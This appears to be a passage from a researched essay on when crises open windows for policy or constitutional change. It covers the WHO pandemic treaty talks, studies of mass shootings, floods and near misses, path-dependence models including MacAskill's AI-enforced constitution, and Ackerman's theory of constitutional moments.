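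Richer countries want companies and researchers to have anonymous access to pathogens' genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Poorer countries fear that they would then hand over their data with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines. It is hard to make a company share anything if nobody knows it used a sequence. In September 2026 delegates were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that a few delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes.

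Negotiators failed to finish the annex in their first eight meetings. The ninth ended on 13 November 2026 with what its co-chair called significant progress, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They plan three more sessions from January to March and hope to finish the annex in time for the assembly in May 2027. If they succeed, the agreement will open for signature more than seven years after the pandemic began. The Option Space counts it as the first legally binding global treaty on pandemic preparedness, although it does not yet bind any country.

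| Event | Already in place | Adopted afterwards | How soon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | US regulator; IAEA | US reforms and INPO; no treaty | INPO in about nine months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | IAEA, its voluntary guidelines, INPO as a model | Two conventions; later WANO | Conventions within five months, WANO in three years |
| Fukushima, 2011 | IAEA, both conventions, WANO | Non-binding action plan | The same year |
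| Ozone hole, 1985 | Vienna Convention; UN Environment Programme | Montreal Protocol | Two years |
| SARS, 2003 | A revision of the health regulations, requested in 1995 | Revised regulations | Two years |
| Ebola, 2014 | Revised regulations | No new binding agreement | n/a |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Revised regulations; WHO | Amended regulations; Pandemic Agreement, not yet open for signature | Over four years; over five years |

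### Five conditions for an international agreement

Norman concludes that a warning is more likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions hold:

- An established institution has the expertise and standing to bring governments together and draft a treaty.
- The evidence about what caused the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders and directly affects several countries.
- Governments' political incentives favour cooperation.
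- A technical or policy response is ready for quick use.

In his view, Chernobyl and the ozone hole largely met the conditions. Three Mile Island did not cause harm across borders. COVID-19 caused harm in every country, and a relevant institution existed, but governments put their own citizens first when vaccines were scarce and disputed whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory.

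The list is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Even if each condition is either present or absent, five conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the table above has only seven events. Norman chose his cases partly because people who work on AI governance often cite them, and people tend to cite memorable successes and failures. He acknowledges that the conditions "overlap messily" and calls the result a rough map of what might matter.

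In some cases, a single fact satisfies two of the conditions. Once DuPont had substitutes for CFCs, a technical response was available and a powerful opponent had changed sides. The radioactive cloud from Chernobyl did harm across borders and made the source of that harm clear. If two conditions nearly always occur together, we can't tell from these cases whether both are necessary.

Clear attribution is probably the weakest item. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet settled whether CFCs had caused the hole over Antarctica. The general theory of ozone depletion was apparently enough. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 damaged relations between the United States and China, but the annex is stuck over who gets vaccines and on what terms. Negotiators would face that problem even if everyone agreed where the virus came from.

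The condition of favourable incentives has the same defect as Kingdon's streams, because an analyst who already knows the result can always find incentives that fit it. It would be much more useful if someone assessed it before the negotiations, perhaps by asking which governments and companies would lose money under the proposed rule.

The existing institution and the ready response are the most useful factors to look for, because anyone can check for them in advance and they were present in the cases where rules followed most quickly. But they aren't sufficient. In 2014 WHO existed, nobody doubted what Ebola was, and it had spread through several countries, yet no new treaty followed.

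### Evidence from larger samples

Comparing many events of the same kind is one way to avoid relying on hand-picked cases. The political scientist Thomas Birkland did this for American policy in *After Disaster* (1997), which covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He counted an event as a focusing event only if policymakers and the public learned of it at almost the same time, so that officials had no head start in deciding how to present it.

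Birkland found that disasters affected the agenda in Congress differently from one policy area to another, and that much depended on who was already organised. A community of scientists and engineers used each new earthquake to argue for safer buildings and better research. Hurricanes had no equivalent group, so discussion afterwards was more about relief for the victims. Hurricanes do enormous damage, so the amount of harm alone can't explain the difference.

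Birkland mostly studied attention, which doesn't always lead to laws. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) traced the effects of mass shootings through to enacted laws. They collected 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 firearm laws from all fifty US states between 1990 and 2014, and listed mass shootings over roughly the same period. A shooting counted if it killed at least four people, wasn't connected with gangs or other crime, and had at least three victims who were neither relatives nor partners of the attacker.

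They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how a state's legislation changes after a shooting with how it changes in other states over the same period. Their model is

E[y(s,t)] = exp(α(s) + λ(t) + δ(s)t + β × Shoot(s,t−1) + γX(s,t))

Here y(s,t) is the number of bills in state s in year t. α(s) accounts for what is normal for the state, λ(t) for anything that affects all states that year, and δ(s)t for the state's own trend. Shoot(s,t−1) is 1 if the state had a mass shooting the year before, and X contains other influences such as unemployment. A shooting multiplies the expected number of bills by exp(β), so β measures its effect. The comparison is fair if the timing of shootings is unrelated to other things that drive gun legislation. Luca and colleagues found that earlier bills and laws didn't predict shootings.

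A mass shooting increased the number of firearm bills in the following year by about 15 per cent, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number by 2.3 per cent. This is a very large response, given that mass shootings caused only about 0.13 per cent of gun deaths. By a rough estimate, about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides would prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. An hour of evening news coverage was associated with a 13 per cent increase in bills. This fits the idea that attention is responsible, but the deadliest shootings also get the most coverage, so the effects of deaths and coverage are hard to separate.

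Where Republicans controlled the legislature, a mass shooting raised the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions by 115 per cent. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on gun laws of any kind where Democrats were in control, and none on laws that tightened restrictions under either party. So a shooting could lead to new laws, but their content depended on who held power and what they already wanted. After a shooting at a school in Parkland, Florida, for example, the state's legislators passed a law that let teachers carry guns in class. Supporters of gun control thought this was the wrong lesson, but the bill's backers thought armed teachers would stop the next attacker.

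These figures have limitations. The researchers hired people to read summaries of the laws and classify each law as loosening or tightening restrictions. The two readers assigned to each summary agreed only 52 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent expected by chance, and the analysis of direction used just 37 per cent of the laws. The estimates for tightening are also imprecise, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. In fact, shootings that killed ten or more people were followed by significantly more tightening under both parties, but this finding rests on only eleven combinations of state and year. The method also can't detect a national response. If a shooting in Connecticut had led all fifty states to pass stricter laws at once, the change would have been counted as an effect of the year rather than of the shooting.

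In Soifer's terms, a shooting is a permissive condition and the legislative majority is a productive one. Organisation probably matters too. Luca and colleagues cite research showing that gun-rights supporters were more likely than gun-control supporters to write letters or give money, and that gun-control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expects supporters of stricter laws to be better prepared in future, with specific policies ready whenever the issue makes the news. It is unknown whether that will change which laws pass.

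None of this is direct evidence about treaties, which need the consent of many governments and not just one majority. But it does show that Norman's list is incomplete, because its conditions cover whether governments will agree on anything, not what they will agree to. A group that expects a disaster to vindicate it should also ask who will be in charge at the time and what lesson they will draw from it.

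### Near misses and complacency

Harm can prompt the wrong reform, and a near miss may not prompt any. People can learn about a danger from a near miss without suffering from it, but they may also conclude that the danger was smaller than they had thought.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), business researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley ran experiments on near misses, which they defined as escapes due partly to luck. In their first study, students and NASA staff rated a manager whose project had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who had failed, so a manager who made a bad decision but got lucky largely avoided criticism for it.

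The next experiments tested what people do after a near miss. Materials published by Dillon and Tinsley show that everyone saw the same data on how often failures occurred, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Its members felt safer, although they didn't necessarily think failure had become less likely.

It is sometimes reasonable to feel safer after surviving something. If nobody knows how strong a new oil platform is, each storm it withstands is some evidence that it is strong. But suppose engineers already know from long experience that platforms of this type fail in one severe storm out of ten. About 73 per cent of them will survive three such storms (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so a manager whose platform has survived three has learned almost nothing about its strength, and the fourth storm is as dangerous as the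 first. The experiments are closer to the second case, because both groups were shown the failure rates.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) later found, in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, that the effect can also go the other way. They studied decisions about hurricanes and about an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimated the danger the next time and took fewer precautions, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. For example, if two families' houses survive a hurricane undamaged, but a tree crushes the house next door to one of them, that family is much more likely to leave when the next hurricane comes.

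These are experiments on individuals, and governments might behave differently, since they have staff whose job is to study accidents. Still, the distinction helps us understand some of the historical cases. Officials could have taken the containment of SARS in four months as proof that the system worked, or as a sign of how bad a more contagious virus would be. At Three Mile Island, the reactor core had partly melted and the country had followed the accident on television, so it was hard to treat the small release of radiation as a success.

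During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the public knew nothing of the torpedo aboard B-59, but it did know that the United States and the Soviet Union had come close to war. The two governments set up a hotline between Moscow and Washington in June 1963 and agreed on a limited ban on nuclear tests that August. Norman suggests that these narrow measures provided a basis for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first agreement to limit strategic arms in 1972.

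## Can these windows be foreseen, how long do they last, and what persists?

Many windows open on dates known in advance. Elections bring in new governments, the parties to a treaty meet to review it, and some laws expire unless legislators renew them. Other windows follow events whose dates nobody could have predicted, such as the Chernobyl explosion. Kingdon made the same distinction between programmes that come up for renewal on schedule and windows that open without notice, for instance after an airliner crash.

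A scheduled window can produce a major decision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, after which its parties had to decide whether to extend it. Governments therefore had 25 years to prepare for the 1995 conference, where they extended the treaty indefinitely.

### Scheduled windows in Canada's Parliament

Kingdon thought that scheduled windows dominated American federal policymaking. *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (Howlett, 1998) tested whether the same was true in Canada. It counted mentions of six issues in the House of Commons and its committees between 1977 and 1992: Native affairs, the constitution, drug abuse, acid rain, nuclear power and capital punishment. It then compared the totals for each of 183 periods of 30 days with news coverage, unemployment, violent crime and the dates of scheduled political events, such as throne speeches,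 in which the government announces its plans for a session of Parliament.

He distinguished four types of window and tested for each separately. The table shows correlations, where 1 would mean two series rise and fall exactly together.

| Type of window | What opens it | What Howlett looked for | What he found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | A scheduled event, such as a budget | Mentions that rise around such events | Some evidence for all six issues |
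| Spillover | A related issue already under discussion | Related issues that rise together | Native affairs and the constitution (0.52); acid rain and nuclear power, weakly (0.10) |
| Discretionary | A politician who takes up a current concern | Mentions that follow news coverage or social conditions | Capital punishment, two months after news coverage (0.34); drugs, weakly, after rises in crime |
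| Random | A crisis or accident | Mentions that look like random noise | None |

To test for random windows, Howlett looked for regular cycles of different lengths in each series, because no cycle would stand out if mentions were random. Acid rain came up in yearly and half-yearly cycles, and the other issues had cycles of their own. He concluded that random windows are rare and that routine ones are the most common.

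The test can't really support the claim about random windows. Parliament doesn't sit all year, so mentions of almost anything will follow its calendar. After a disaster, mentions would probably jump and then fall away over several months, so each month would resemble the one before, unlike in random noise, where each month is unrelated to the last. Chernobyl happened in the middle of the period, and this test could have missed even a large response to it.

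The evidence for routine windows is better but still modest. The correlations with throne speeches range from 0.12 to 0.22, so these speeches account for less than 5 per cent of the variation in any issue. Stuart Soroka criticised Howlett's data, statistics and reading of the theories in *Policy Agenda-Setting Theory Revisited* (1999). Howlett replied in his *Rejoinder to Stuart Soroka* that he had not meant his articles to be definitive.

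Howlett also measured how much issues were discussed, not whether laws passed. He suggests that issues may come and go in Parliament on a regular cycle without legislators acting on them. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, likewise treats putting an issue on the agenda and getting a policy adopted as separate problems. So even if routine windows are the most common, they may not be when the most important laws pass.

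### Predicting a window without knowing its date

People can often predict that an unscheduled window will open without being able to say when. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied US floods that led the president to declare a disaster. Of the 2,704 counties in his data, 92 per cent had at least one such flood between 1990 and 2007, and the median county had three.

Three floods in 18 years is one every six years. Gallagher found no sign that a flood in one year changes the chance of another the next year. If that is right, the chance that a typical county will have at least one flood in the next ten years is

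1 − (5/6)^10 ≈ 0.84

An official in such a county who wants stricter building rules could therefore draft them now with a good chance of needing them within a decade. This only works for events that happen often enough to have a known rate. It doesn't help with new kinds of disaster or with revolutions, which Kuran thinks surprise people because opponents of a regime hide their views.

### How quickly attention fades

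Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public alarm about most domestic "crises" in America has less to do with real conditions than with a cycle of growing interest followed by boredom. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

1. **The pre-problem stage.** Conditions may already be bad, but hardly anyone except specialists is interested.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Something makes the public notice, and people are confident that the problem can be solved.
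3. **Realising the cost of significant progress.** People learn how much money a solution would take and who would have to give something up.
4. **Gradual decline of public interest.** Some people are discouraged, others are bored, and another issue is entering its second stage.
5. **The post-problem stage.** Attention has moved elsewhere, but the agencies and programmes set up in the meantime usually carry on.

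The second stage is the easiest time to pass a law, partly because people don't yet know what it will cost them. By the third stage, those who would have to pay have started to object. B. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that government reorganisation peaked either when public concern was greatest or immediately afterwards. New agencies tend to remain after public concern fades, which is also one explanation for the growth of government after crises.

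New events can keep an issue in the news. The political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), says journalists cover a dramatic event intensively and then move on unless something else happens. He adds that they struggle to build a compelling story around consensus, so a reform that everyone supports may drop out of the news sooner than a controversial one.

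People can also keep caring about an issue after they stop paying attention to it. Downs's example was the environment, and according to Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment*, large majorities of Americans later remained strongly committed to environmental protection even though most had turned their attention elsewhere. Campaigners therefore can't infer from a collapse in news coverage that public support has collapsed too.

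Downs says the length of the stages varies from issue to issue. This is realistic, but it makes the cycle hard to refute and of little use to someone who needs to know whether they have three weeks or three years.

### Flood insurance after a flood

Gallagher's study measures how long a disaster affects one kind of behaviour, buying flood insurance. American home insurance doesn't cover flooding, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price and doesn't raise it after a flood, so changes in the number of policies are a reasonable measure of how worried people are.

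He compared flooded communities with others in the same state, much as Luca and colleagues compared states after mass shootings, using the model

ln y(c,t) = Σ β(τ)W(c,τ) + α(c) + γ(s,t) + ε(c,t)

y(c,t) is the number of policies per person in community c in year t. W(c,τ) is 1 if the community had a flood τ years earlier, and β(τ) is roughly the percentage difference in policies per person from the year before the flood. The other terms account for differences between communities, statewide changes and chance.

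Take-up rose by 8 per cent in the year of the flood and was 9 per cent above its earlier level the year after, so a town with 200 policies before the flood would have about 218 at the peak. Take-up then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. When the same community flooded again, take-up rose and declined in the same way.

The reaction had little to do with new information about the danger. Most communities have decades of flood records, so another flood adds little to them. Take-up rose about as much after cheap floods as after expensive ones. It also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, and that increase lasted six years. These homeowners reacted just as strongly when the flooded community had a very different flood history from their own.

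The decline is harder to explain. Residents may forget the flood, or those who remember it may move away and be replaced by people who don't. Take-up fell faster in growing communities, which suggests that newcomers matter, but the effect of a flood was not significantly different in high-migration counties. Gallagher had data on the number of policies in each community but not on who held them, so he couldn't settle the question.

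The insurance evidence does not show that political windows also last nine years. A homeowner can buy insurance alone and at any time, but a law needs many legislators to care about the same problem at once. Even at the peak, most of the communities' residents had not bought extra insurance.

How long a response lasts depends partly on what happens if nobody acts. Flood insurance lapses if a homeowner does nothing, but most laws stay in force until someone repeals them. Gallagher mentions multi-year contracts and automatic renewal as ways to keep more people insured after their worry fades.

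### How long the results last

Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, argue that a critical juncture must be short relative to what follows. They think it could be sensible to treat a whole decade as a juncture if the outcome is a century away, but not if it is only a year away. They call the underlying ratio *temporal leverage*:

temporal leverage = length of the legacy / length of the juncture

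The US Constitution has been in force for about 237 years, and the convention took 116 days to write it, so its leverage is about 750 so far. But the juncture arguably also included the burst of amendments in the first six years, which would reduce the leverage to about 40. The ratio is useful for comparing junctures only if they are all dated the same way, and it leaves out significance and contingency.

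Another problem is which junctures to count. *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, edited by David Collier and Gerardo Munck, defines a juncture as critical only if it leaves an identifiable legacy, so it is partly true by definition that the outcomes of critical junctures last. Capoccia and Kelemen avoid this by including cases in which major change was possible but the old arrangement survived. Capoccia's earlier work on European democracies between the world wars covered both those that collapsed and those that survived a crisis.

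### A model of early and late choices

The Pólya urn is a simple model of why early choices might matter more than late ones. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. Every red draw makes red more likely the next time, much as each company that adopts a technical standard makes it more attractive to others.

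Suppose there are r red balls among n. The chance of drawing red is r/n, so the expected share of red after the next draw is

(r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1) = r/n

This is exactly the present share. The same is true at every later step, so the expected final share also equals the present share.

Suppose someone adds one extra red ball. If they add it to one red and one blue, the expected final share of red rises from 50 per cent to 2/3, or about 66.7 per cent. If they wait until there are 50 of each, it rises to only 51/101, or about 50.5 per cent, so the early ball has about 34 times the effect.

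However, it doesn't give much control over the result. With two red balls and one blue, red still has a one in four chance of ending up in the minority. In the urn with 50 of each, the final share of red will be between 40 and 60 per cent about 95 per cent of the time, so by then the outcome is easy to predict but hard to change. This is a version of Vaintrob's trade-off between precision and reach.

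The urn model has no windows, because the urn only ever becomes more rigid. To represent a revolution, we would have to remove all but one ball of each colour, after which adding a single red ball would again raise the expected share of red to 66.7 per cent. The model also leaves out opponents who add blue balls in response, and it doesn't represent whether red is better than blue.

The urn model also leaves out the power of some actors to add thousands of balls at once. Capoccia and Kelemen criticise political scientists for borrowing models in which many small, random events decide the outcome. In one such model, the economist Brian Arthur imagines cars arriving on an island with no traffic rules. Drivers' reactions and dogs running into the road could determine which side everyone ends up using. In Europe, governments often made that decision. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule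 in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French practice to countries including Belgium, Switzerland and Poland.

### Could advanced AI make an arrangement permanent?

Political scientists who study critical junctures generally expect a juncture's effects to end. The framework chapter of *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* asks researchers to consider how long a legacy lasts and when it ends, which "inevitably must occur at some point". MacAskill thinks advanced AI could create exceptions.

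MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) argues that improving the future may be about as important as ensuring that humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and the future would then be only 10 per cent as good as it could be. Removing the risk to survival would add 2 per cent of the best feasible future's value (0.2 × 0.1). Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9). But this is a reason to act now only if today's actions have lasting effects, which the essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues is possible.

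MacAskill's main example is a constitution enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. People would train an AGI to understand the constitution, make enforcing it the AGI's goal, and give it the power to do so. They would store copies of this AGI in several places so no single disaster could destroy them all. As later AI systems learned and changed, people could reload the original to check that the newer ones were still faithful to the constitution. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, two of the US Constitution's framers, and letting them decide cases.

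He also expects advanced technology to remove some of the usual causes of change. Rulers might never die, and people might be able to choose their successors' preferences or make their own permanent. New inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once there was nothing important left to invent. If star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners might keep them indefinitely. MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks there is a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid AI progress, will begin within ten years.

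The ghosts are a less reassuring example than they seem. In 1791 Hamilton thought the Constitution allowed Congress to create a national bank, and Madison thought it didn't. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed a law creating another one. Anyone who summoned his ghost would have to choose between the Madison of 1791 and the Madison of 1816. An AI might preserve one interpretation perfectly, but its designers would have to choose that interpretation, and it might turn out badly in situations they hadn't imagined. The proposal also assumes that designers can give an AI a goal and be sure the AI will keep it.

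Another objection is that a society that can't change may lose to more adaptable rivals. If so, the technologies on MacAskill's list could make the world less stable, because they would also let people experiment with new kinds of minds and institutions. His answer depends on defence being permanently easier than attack, or on one group gaining so much power that it has no serious rivals. Both are possible, but we have little evidence about either.

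MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his position is that doing anything useful may be too hard. One could believe that an AI-enforced constitution would last for millions of years and still doubt that anything people do today will affect its contents. His suggestions include making commitments explicitly temporary and slowing down the intelligence explosion, both meant to keep options open.

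### Change between crises

The political scientists Wolfgang Streeck, Kathleen Thelen and James Mahoney question whether crises are as important as the theories in this section suggest, because they think much institutional change is gradual and happens in ordinary times. Streeck and Thelen, whom Capoccia and Kelemen quote, add that there is often "considerable continuity through and in spite of historical break points". So someone who looks only at crises may miss important changes and exaggerate the effect of dramatic events.

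Gradual change can take several forms:

- **Layering:** People add new rules to old ones. A government that can't abolish the state pension might introduce tax breaks for private saving, and after thirty years most well-paid workers might rely mainly on their private pensions.
- **Drift:** The rules stay the same while circumstances change. Congress left the US federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour for fifteen years after 2009. Prices rose, so the lowest-paid workers could buy less with it, although nobody had voted for a cut.
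- **Conversion:** People use existing rules for a new purpose or interpret them differently. In 1896 the US Supreme Court decided that racially segregated railway carriages were compatible with the Fourteenth Amendment. In 1954 it decided that segregated public schools were not. The amendment's wording was the same both times.

Because of conversion, counting amendments can overstate the Constitution's rigidity. The text has been very hard to change, but some of what it permits has changed a great deal. Its temporal leverage of 750 is therefore a better measure of how long the document has lasted than of how long the framers' intentions have.

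Baumgartner and Jones's budget data don't refute the gradualists, because the many small changes in the middle of their histogram can add up to a large one over twenty years. Drift may not appear in the data at all if funding stays the same while the need for it grows. But a historian can make any reform look gradual by dividing it into small enough steps, so historians should have an independent test of how much changed at each step.

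The two views overlap. Mahoney has also written about critical junctures, and emphasised how much individual choices can matter in them. Capoccia and Kelemen accept that gradual models explain some changes, and they distinguish a critical juncture from a tipping point, where a slowly growing pressure passes a threshold. If a pension fund has been losing money for decades, the year it runs out will be dramatic, but ministers may have few options left by then. In such cases, the best time to act is years earlier, when there is no window and hardly anyone is paying attention.

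## What is a constitutional moment?

The Supreme Court's reversal on racial segregation changed the US Constitution in practice without changing its text. Bruce Ackerman thinks Americans have made several of their biggest constitutional changes outside the formal amendment process. In his theory of constitutional moments, he tries to explain when such a change deserves the same authority as an amendment. He uses the term more strictly than is usual because he also requires a movement to win the public's considered support several times.

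In *The Living Constitution*, Ackerman (2007) shows how little the Constitution's text reveals by imagining a brilliant foreign lawyer who knows American history mainly from the amendments. The lawyer sees that the Twenty-First Amendment ended Prohibition in 1933, the year Franklin Roosevelt took office, and concludes that Roosevelt's New Deal was a revolt against overambitious federal regulation. In fact the New Deal greatly expanded federal regulation, but no amendment records this.

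### Ordinary and higher lawmaking

Ackerman's *We the People* calls the United States a "dualist democracy" because it makes law on two tracks. On the ordinary track, politicians decide things while most citizens are busy with their own lives. The higher track is for rare periods when a war, an economic disaster or an appeal to conscience gets normally passive people to argue and organise. A movement that succeeds on the higher track changes the constitution, and later politicians can't undo that change with an ordinary law. They have to win the same kind of public support.

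Whether a movement has earned this depends on the depth, breadth and decisiveness of its support. In *De-Schooling Constitutional Law*, Ackerman explains that in practice, leaders and their followers must win a series of elections against opponents who had a fair chance of beating them. He divides the process into five stages, which are easiest to follow in the New Deal.

| Stage | What happens | New Deal |
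| --- | --- | --- |
| Signalling | Fundamental change gets onto the public agenda | Roosevelt wins the 1932 election during the Depression |
| Proposing | The movement puts forward specific measures and meets resistance | Congress passes new economic laws; the Supreme Court strikes several down in 1935 and 1936 |
| Triggering | An election gives the movement a mandate | Roosevelt wins 46 of the 48 states in 1936 |
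| Ratifying | The resisting institution gives way | The Court begins upholding economic regulation in spring 1937 |
| Consolidating | The movement wins again and its opponents stop contesting the basic change | Roosevelt wins in 1940 and fills the Court with his appointees |

Justice Owen Roberts cast his decisive vote in the first of the 1937 cases in December 1936, two months before Roosevelt threatened to add justices to the Court. The threat can't explain that vote, even though it makes the Court's change of direction look like a surrender. The 1936 landslide might explain the vote.

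The Founding and Reconstruction proceeded differently, but both broke existing rules. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, any change needed the consent of all thirteen states. The Philadelphia convention declared that nine would be enough and bypassed the state governments by asking for special ratifying conventions.

After the Civil War, Southern state governments helped ratify the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. Most of them then rejected the Fourteenth, which promised equal protection of the laws. Congress responded by putting those states under military rule and making ratification a condition of their readmission. *Bruce 3.0* (Balkin, 2014) summarises Ackerman's argument that if the Thirteenth Amendment is legal, the Fourteenth can't be, because governments entitled to ratify the first were also entitled to reject the second. Ackerman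 answers that Reconstruction's authority came from the voters, who had given the Republicans a sweeping victory in 1866 after President Andrew Johnson campaigned against the Fourteenth Amendment.

Constitutional moments unfold over years. In *We the People*, each decisive decade follows a generation or more of agitation. Ackerman once held that the decisive period should last no more than about ten years, so that the same public would both consider and approve a proposal. He later gave the civil rights movement a similar status, although that period lasted about twenty years from the 1954 school segregation decision. Balkin calls the word "moment" a misnomer and adds that most attempts to bring one about fail.

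### Could the test approve the wrong settlement?

The legal scholar John McGinnis, in Law & Liberty's *Civil Rights and Constitutional Moments*, objects that voters may not know they are changing the constitution. With a formal amendment, everyone can at least see what is being proposed. Ackerman (2014), in *A Third Founding*, replies that surveys repeatedly find only a small share of the public knows the basic rules of government, so formal amendments don't guarantee an informed public either. That is a fair point about voters, but judges still lack the text and date that an amendment would give them. Two judges who agree that something important happened in 1937 may still disagree about what the public approved.

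Balkin has a similar worry about the five stages. Ackerman worked them out after 1937, from changes he already considered fundamental. If other upheavals also count as fundamental, the model would have to change to fit them. Balkin thinks a new constitutional regime began in the 1980s, whereas Ackerman sees only failed attempts at one. They disagree about the same history, so the theory evidently leaves a lot to judgement.

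*The Forgotten Constitutional Moment* (McConnell, 1994) raises the more troubling possibility that the test would also approve the settlement that ended Reconstruction. The history fits the stages quite well. Democrats opposed to Reconstruction won the House of Representatives in 1874. After the disputed presidential election of 1876, the Republicans kept the presidency but stopped using federal troops to protect the remaining Republican governments in the South. The Supreme Court struck down a major civil rights law in 1883, and in 1894 Congress repealed much of the legislation protecting black voters. If this was a constitutional moment, segregation had something like the authority of an amendment, and the Court had no authority to strike it down in 1954.

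No direct reply from Ackerman to McConnell is known, but Ackerman's requirement that opponents have a fair chance suggests one. White paramilitaries in the South murdered and intimidated black voters, so the voters' side did not lose a fair contest. But Reconstruction may then fail the same requirement. In *New Deals*, The New Republic's account of Ackerman's theory, the Civil War amendments depended on unlawful force that coerced Southern states into approving measures they opposed.

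One could answer that Congress used force to let more people vote, while the paramilitaries used it to keep people from voting. That seems to be the morally important difference, but counting election victories doesn't capture it, so Ackerman's test needs a separate principle about who has to be included in "the People".

### Writing rules in a crisis

Even if the right people take part, they may choose badly. The political theorist Jon Elster points out in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995) that a constitution is supposed to last indefinitely, so it should be written in the calmest conditions possible. But people rarely bother to write one until after a revolution, a lost war, the fall of a regime or the birth of a new state, when passions are high and time is short.

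One example is the night of 4 August 1789 in France. With peasants attacking manors across the country, deputies in the National Assembly competed to renounce feudal privileges. By early morning they had agreed to abolish a large part of the old social order, and they then spent a week working out exactly what they had agreed to. Many of these changes were long overdue, but few people would want a legislature to make decisions this way.

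Waiting for calm may remove the motive to write a constitution, so Elster looks for procedures that reduce the harm of writing one in a crisis. He favours a mixture of public and secret meetings, because delegates who meet only in public tend to make speeches and find it embarrassing to change their minds, while those who meet only in secret can trade favours that harm everyone else. He also prefers a special assembly to an ordinary legislature, whose members would decide their own future powers.

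Reformers can also avoid the problem by drafting in advance, as Kingdon's policy specialists do, but they don't know what the crisis will reveal or which compromises will be needed to end it.

### How long constitutions last

For *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected data on more than 900 national constitutions written since 1789 and estimated a median lifespan of 19 years. By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson had proposed that every constitution should expire after 19 years. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive when a constitution was adopted would die within that time.

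As a rough guide to what this implies, suppose every constitution had the same chance of being replaced each year, h. Then

(1 − h)^19 = 0.5, so h ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 per cent a year. About one constitution in six would survive for 50 years, and only about one in 5,700 would reach the US Constitution's present age of roughly 237. The risk is not really constant, but someone who expects a new constitution to last for centuries is still relying on a very unusual example.

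Constitutions tended to last longer if more groups took part in making them, if they were reasonably easy to amend, and if they were detailed. The last finding is surprising, since a detailed text might seem likely to become outdated. Elkins and his colleagues think groups that have bargained over the details understand the deal better and have more invested in it.

These are correlations, and a country whose main groups already get along will find it easier both to include them all and to keep the constitution they agree on. The link with easy amendment may also partly reflect how the data are coded. A constitution counts as surviving even if a government rewrites half of it through amendments, but it counts as replaced if the same changes come in a new document. The US Constitution has lasted without two of the three features, since it is short and very hard to amend. Ackerman's theory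 offers the explanation that Americans found other ways to change it.

### Philadelphia, 1787

James Madison is probably the best-known person to have prepared for a constitutional moment. In 1786, working partly from books Jefferson had sent from Paris, he wrote a study of earlier confederations, including the ancient Greek leagues, the Swiss cantons and the Dutch republic. The following spring he wrote a second paper, on what was wrong with the American confederation. He reached Philadelphia for the Constitutional Convention in early May 1787, well before most of the other delegates.

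The convention couldn't start until delegates from enough states had arrived. The Virginians used the delay to meet every day and write what became the Virginia Plan, a set of fifteen resolutions for a new national government with its own legislature, executive and courts. Edmund Randolph, Virginia's governor, presented it on 29 May, four days after the convention opened. Congress had authorised the delegates only to revise the Articles, but after Randolph's presentation they mostly debated the Virginians' plan to replace them. The main rival, the New Jersey Plan, didn't appear until mid-June.

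Preparation explains much of what the convention discussed, but much less of what the delegates decided. Madison wanted Congress to be able to veto state laws, but the convention rejected the idea. He also wanted representation by population in both houses, but the small states secured equal votes in the Senate. The historian Forrest McDonald found that Madison took a clear position on 71 proposals and lost on 40 of them.

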